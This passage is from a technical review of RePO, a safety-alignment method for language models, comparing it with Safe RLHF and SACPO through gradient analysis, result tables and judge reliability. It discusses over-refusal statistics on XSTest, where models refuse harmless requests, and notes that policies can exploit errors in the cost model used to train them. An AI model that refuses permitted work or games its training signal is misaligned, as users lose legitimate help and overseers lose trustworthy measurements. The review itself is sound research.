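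Because RePO's critic is not trained on the rectified cost {C}+, RePO is stricter than its objective on prompts that the policy usually handles safely. Suppose the critic predicts a cost of −10 and the response has a cost of 0.1. RePO's cost advantage is then 10.1, whereas a critic trained on {C}+ would predict about zero and give an advantage of about 0.1. RePO therefore heavily penalizes a barely unsafe response that the rectified objective would penalize only slightly.

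A formula covers both cases. Let V be the critic's predicted cost for a prompt. Leaving out the KL term and clipping, the average cost part of the policy update on that prompt is

−λ/(1 + λ) · (∇E[{C}+] − V · ∇P(C > 0)),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters and P(C > 0) is the probability of an unsafe response. The first term lowers the average rectified cost, as intended. The second would average out to zero if the update covered all responses, but it covers only the unsafe ones. When V is negative, this term also lowers the probability of an unsafe response, whatever its size. When V is positive, it works in the opposite direction, though with an accurate critic the pushes on unsafe responses still average out downward. As training makes more prompts safe, V turns negative on more of them, and the algorithm comes closer to penalising the number of unsafe responses.

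The KL term has a fixed weight in the objective, so a large enough λ outweighs it, but Algorithm 1 includes it in the token costs, which λ multiplies. The KL penalty on unsafe responses therefore grows with λ. With the Alpaca-7B settings, a point of cost never counts for more than 1/β = 20 times a point of KL, however large λ becomes. Even without the cap, then, the algorithm cannot reach the limit in which the penalised optimum approaches the safe one.

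The published formulas of both RePO and Safe RLHF also have a smaller problem with clipping. L_c takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, and the objective then subtracts it. Because training should lower L_c, taking the minimum clips the wrong side. It stops updates that would correct a move in the wrong direction and lets moves in the right direction continue past the clipping range. Combining the reward and cost advantages before clipping would fix this. The error has no effect on the first update from a batch, when every ratio ω_h is 1.

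Finally, λ cannot decrease, so a few very harmful early batches can leave it too high for the rest of training. This does less damage than it would with a plain cost, because λ has no effect on responses that the cost model scores as safe. The damage is to harmless answers that the cost model wrongly scores as unsafe. When λ is at its cap, helpfulness gets only a sixteenth of its usual weight for such an answer, and if the policy is normally safe on that prompt, the cost term strongly discourages it.

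## Results on PKU-SafeRLHF and what they establish

If Safe RLHF lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones, a model trained with it should still give some unsafe responses even when the average cost is acceptable, and RePO should remove them. Peng and colleagues tested this by training Alpaca-7B with both methods on three sets of prompts, chosen so that the average cost of the model's responses before training was above zero on one set, near zero on another and below zero on the third. On the third set, the model already met Safe RLHF's constraint. They ran the training with five random seeds and counted the unsafe responses in each batch of 128.

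By the last training steps, RePO left only a few unsafe responses per batch, while about a third of each batch (about 43 responses) was still unsafe under Safe RLHF. An average safety constraint can be satisfied even with that many unsafe responses. In their text, Peng and colleagues do not link these figures to any one of the three prompt sets.

These runs are the most direct evidence for safety compensation, and the only ones with repeated seeds. However, they measure safety on training batches, and the cost model that guides the training also counts the unsafe responses. The number of unsafe responses remaining depends on how heavily cost is weighted against reward, but the training appendix lists no settings for Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B.

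### The main comparison

The main experiments add a second baseline, SACPO (stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimization; Akifumi Wachi and colleagues, 2024), which runs DPO first on helpfulness preferences and then on safety preferences. Tran, Wachi and colleagues explain why two steps are enough in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025). The best policy under Safe RLHF's average constraint is the best policy for helpfulness alone, reweighted by exp(λ/β · safety score). The second round of DPO can therefore use the helpful model as its reference and β/λ as its KL coefficient. SACPO thus has the same average constraint as Safe RLHF but needs no reinforcement learning.

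The table gives results for Alpaca-7B. The reward and cost columns come from the first version of the paper and show changes from the starting model, whose average cost was 6.24. The cost-model columns cover the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, and the GPT-4o column covers a wider set.

| Method | Change in reward | Change in cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | – | – | 43.99% | 24% |
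| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | −0.04 | −6.93 | 80.72% | 59.50% |

RePO ranks first in every column. SACPO's cost-model safety rate was 75.85% in the first version of the paper and 80.72% in the February 2025 revision. That 4.9-point change is nearly as large as RePO's 5.5-point lead over Safe RLHF. Peng and colleagues state only that RePO "outperforms strong baseline methods" in the NeurIPS abstract, without giving figures.

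Safe RLHF lowers the average cost almost as far as RePO does, but 9.4% of its responses are unsafe, compared with 3.9% of RePO's. This fits the claim that a model can have a low average cost and still give unsafe responses.

The same columns don't support the other half of the compensation story, that Safe RLHF offsets its unsafe responses by being too cautious elsewhere. If it did, its safe responses should have lower costs than RePO's. RePO's average cost is 1.35 points lower than Safe RLHF's, and turning 5.5% of responses from unsafe to safe would explain this gap only if the cost of each one fell by about 25 points. If the typical fall is smaller, RePO's other responses, nearly all of them safe, must also have lower costs on average than Safe RLHF's. RePO's objective doesn't reward lowering the cost of responses that are already safe, but a model that learns firm refusals on some prompts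 may use them on others.

### Results by dataset

GPT-4o judged responses to 518 prompts. Peng and colleagues drew 100 from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set and took the rest from four collections that Federico Bianchi and colleagues had used in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2024):

- PhysicalSafety (100 prompts) contains instructions that conflict with common sense about physical danger. One asks for a reason to hold soda in the mouth for an hour to remove plaque.
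- CoNa (178) tests whether a model will write hateful text.
- Controversial (40) covers disputed topics.
- MaliciousInstructions (100) consists of harmful requests that GPT-3 wrote.

GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 10, and a score above 5 counted as safe. The totals for the two starting models and for Llama3.2-3B are averages of the published rates, weighted by the number of prompts.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | PhysicalSafety | CoNa | Controversial | MaliciousInstructions | All |
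|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alpaca-7B** | 48.0% | 16.0% | 19.8% | 20.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| RePO | 94.0% | 49.0% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 84.7% | 72.03% |
| Safe RLHF | 81.0% | 22.0% | 42.7% | 50.0% | 66.3% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | 69.0% | 33.0% | 63.5% | 80.5% | 61.2% | 59.50% |
| **Llama3.2-3B** | 37.0% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 22.5% | 15.6% | 22% |
| RePO | 86.0% | 49.0% | 68.0% | 70.0% | 71.4% | 69% |
| Safe RLHF | 73.0% | 24.0% | 42.6% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 46% |
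| SACPO | 35.0% | 11.0% | 25.9% | 47.4% | 18.6% | 25% |

RePO's weakest set is PhysicalSafety. It more than doubles Safe RLHF's rate of safe responses there on both models, but about half of its responses are still unsafe. The cost model may be the reason, since RePO can penalise only the harm that its cost model detects. GPT-4o's instructions list 14 kinds of harm, in line with the categories behind the PKU-SafeRLHF labels. Only one of them, misinformation about ethics, laws and safety, clearly covers bad advice about soda and teeth. Peng and colleagues did not use the cost model to grade the four outside collections because it might be inaccurate on unfamiliar data.

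SACPO beats RePO on the Controversial prompts with Alpaca-7B. Its published rate of 80.5% must be a slip, since no whole number of responses out of 40 gives that figure. A rate of 80.0%, or 32 responses, fits SACPO's overall total. RePO's 67.5% is 27 responses, so SACPO leads by five prompts, which is too few to rank the methods.

GPT-4o also compared responses in pairs, giving each response an overall score from 1 to 10. Against Safe RLHF, RePO won 49% of the comparisons and lost 12% on Alpaca-7B, and won 44% and lost 23% on Llama3.2-3B. The rest were ties. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, however, each method won 42% with Llama3.2-3B, even though GPT-4o rated 86% of RePO's responses safe and only 73% of Safe RLHF's. In the pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o had to put harmlessness first but also consider helpfulness and detail. Making RePO's responses safer may have made them somewhat less useful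 on these prompts, though 100 comparisons are too few to be sure.

SACPO is a poor baseline on Llama3.2-3B. It raised the overall safety rate only from 22% to about 25%, and on PKU-SafeRLHF and PhysicalSafety it scored below the starting model. Peng and colleagues reused settings from the original SACPO paper, including a β/λ of 0.0125. When they asked the model for a baseball player's home address, it wrote a paragraph of loosely related baseball news. Tran and colleagues found that combining a small β/λ with too much training sometimes corrupts a model's text, and something similar may have happened here. RePO's 92% to 4% win over this model on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts is therefore weak evidence about the effect of rectification.

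### Whether rectification explains the gains

Peng and colleagues present the comparison with Safe RLHF as an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect. An ablation of rectification would require two runs that differ only in rectification, but the main results don't include such a pair.

For Alpaca-7B, the Safe RLHF model is Beaver-v1.0, a checkpoint that Dai and colleagues trained and released. They used their own settings and did not use RePO's reward scale, which makes cost count at least ten times as much as reward on unsafe responses. That scale could make a model safer even without a rectifier.

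The comparison on Llama3.2-3B is better matched, because Peng and colleagues trained both models. Both runs used the same range and step size for λ, KL coefficient, sampling temperature and PTX coefficient. But the policy learning rate was 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ for RePO and 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ for Safe RLHF, so the same gradient could move RePO's policy 2.5 times as far. RePO also multiplied rewards by 0.05, while Safe RLHF's settings list no reward scale. If Safe RLHF had none, its λ would have to reach 20 to weigh cost against reward as heavily as RePO does at the minimum λ of 1.

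Even with identical settings, two differences would remain, because RePO ignores the costs of safe responses and never lowers λ. A run with unrectified costs and a λ that cannot fall would separate their effects. In the earlier worked example, the high λ made the policy safe and the rectifier kept it useful. If real models behave the same way, most of RePO's safety gain comes from the high λ, and rectification matters mainly for helpfulness.

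The main table also reports only one trained model per method, so we can't estimate how much the results vary between training runs. On Alpaca-7B, RePO leads Safe RLHF by 21 points in GPT-4o's ratings. This lead is about seven standard errors, so the choice of prompts is very unlikely to explain it, but the standard error doesn't include variation between training runs.

### How far to trust the judges

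Peng and colleagues evaluated RePO with the same cost model they used to train it. A policy can learn to exploit errors in the model it is trained against, so a high score from that model is weak evidence of safety. Safe RLHF shares this advantage because Dai and colleagues trained Beaver-v1.0 against the same cost model, whereas SACPO was never trained against it. Accordingly, Safe RLHF scores about 10 points higher than SACPO under the cost model but about 8 points lower when GPT-4o is the judge. Peng and colleagues suggest that SACPO avoids overfitting to errors in the reward and cost models.

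RePO leads on safety under both judges, GPT-4o and the cost model. GPT-4o's ratings on the 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts put it 13 points ahead of Safe RLHF, a larger margin than the cost model gives on the full test set. RePO's safety advantage over the released Safe RLHF checkpoint is therefore probably real, whatever caused it.

The evidence on helpfulness is weaker. RePO's gain of 1.01 was measured with the same reward model used to train it, and GPT-4o did not score helpfulness separately. Because the pairwise instructions favor detail, a longer refusal can beat a shorter one that is just as safe. When asked for the baseball player's address, the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B refused in one sentence. RePO's version refused at length, suggested following the player on social media, and added a disclaimer that a machine-learning model had written the response.

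Peng and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard, but they offer sample responses instead of a human study. Kim and colleagues ran a human study for SafeDPO, and its results disagreed with the automatic scores. Five annotators labelled two responses per method to each of 100 PKU-SafeRLHF questions. They gave the starting model a helpfulness score of 0.868, compared with 0.497 for Safe RLHF and 0.499 for SafeDPO, although neither GPT-4 nor the learned reward model had ranked the starting model first. Kim and colleagues attribute the conflict to different definitions of helpfulness in the dataset and in their study. They also warn that GPT-4 may favour safer answers when judging helpfulness. A higher reward for RePO may therefore not mean users would find it more helpful.

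### Refusing harmless requests

Peng and colleagues attribute both overly restrictive and unsafe responses to average constraints, but none of their tests measures how often a model refuses harmless requests. They could have used XSTest to measure this. Paul Röttger and colleagues published it in 2023, with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones. Many of the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, such as one asking how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*.

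Kim and colleagues ran XSTest on SafeDPO and several baselines, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. SafeDPO responded safely to all the unsafe prompts but fully or partly refused 31 of the harmless ones (12.4%). Safe RLHF refused only 8 harmless prompts (3.2%) and responded safely to 84.5% of the unsafe ones. SACPO refused 2.4% of the harmless prompts and responded safely to 86% of the unsafe ones.

The two methods with average constraints rarely refused harmless prompts, while SafeDPO, which constrains every response, refused them about four times as often as Safe RLHF. These results fit poorly with the claim that averaging makes models too cautious. Kim and colleagues link SafeDPO's caution to its hard constraint. RePO aims to satisfy the same constraint, so it could have the same weakness, although it learns differently and doesn't apply a cost penalty to safe responses. XSTest also misses subtler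 over-restriction, such as needless warnings in an otherwise complete answer.

Errors in the cost model could add to the problem, because RePO penalises harmless responses that the model scores as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords more than to meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response says this is impossible without a lockpick and recommends a locksmith. The cost model marks this response as unsafe, and does the same with a refusal that calls social engineering "dangerous and unethical". These are selected examples from a paper that promotes a rival cost model, so they show that such errors occur but not how often.

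### Evidence from other groups

Tran and colleagues provide independent evidence that models can be safe overall and still fail on particular subjects. They tested Safe RLHF and SACPO models on 4,488 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, 68 from each of 66 categories. Two safety classifiers, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3, judged the responses. The models were generally safer than before training but remained weak in some areas, especially adult content. The Safe RLHF models included Beaver-v1.0, the checkpoint that Peng and colleagues used as a baseline. Only Beaver-v2.0 was sufficiently safe on every topic, and it was less helpful than the model that training started from.

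These findings match the symptom that Peng and colleagues describe, but they don't show that the average constraint causes it. Tran and colleagues found that adult content was not scarce or unusually badly labelled in the training data, and that the starting model was not especially weak on it. They suggest that some categories may be harder to align and that categories may affect one another. They did not compare average constraints with per-response ones.

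They also found a form of over-restriction that does not depend on trade-offs between prompts. After safety training, their models gave higher scores to words that begin refusals, even when the prompt consisted of random tokens. Subtracting this bias during generation made the models more helpful without making them less safe. RePO might produce the same bias, since its cost penalty also pushes the policy away from unsafe answers and towards refusals.

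No independent group appears to have replicated RePO or used it as an experimental baseline. Kim and colleagues do not cite or test it. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 paper by "Peng et al." alongside Safe RLHF and describes it in a way that fits RePO, but does not include it in the experiments.

They applied Safe RLHF to models that already had safety training. Llama3-8B-Instruct gave harmful responses to 3.3% of PKU-SafeRLHF prompts before Safe RLHF and 6.5% afterwards. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, the rate rose from 7.5% to 41.3%. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.4% to 51.7%. Peng and colleagues applied RePO to two models fine-tuned only on general instructions, and they did not test general abilities such as mathematics.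 Their results therefore do not show whether RePO would improve a model that is already fairly safe or damage it as Safe RLHF did.
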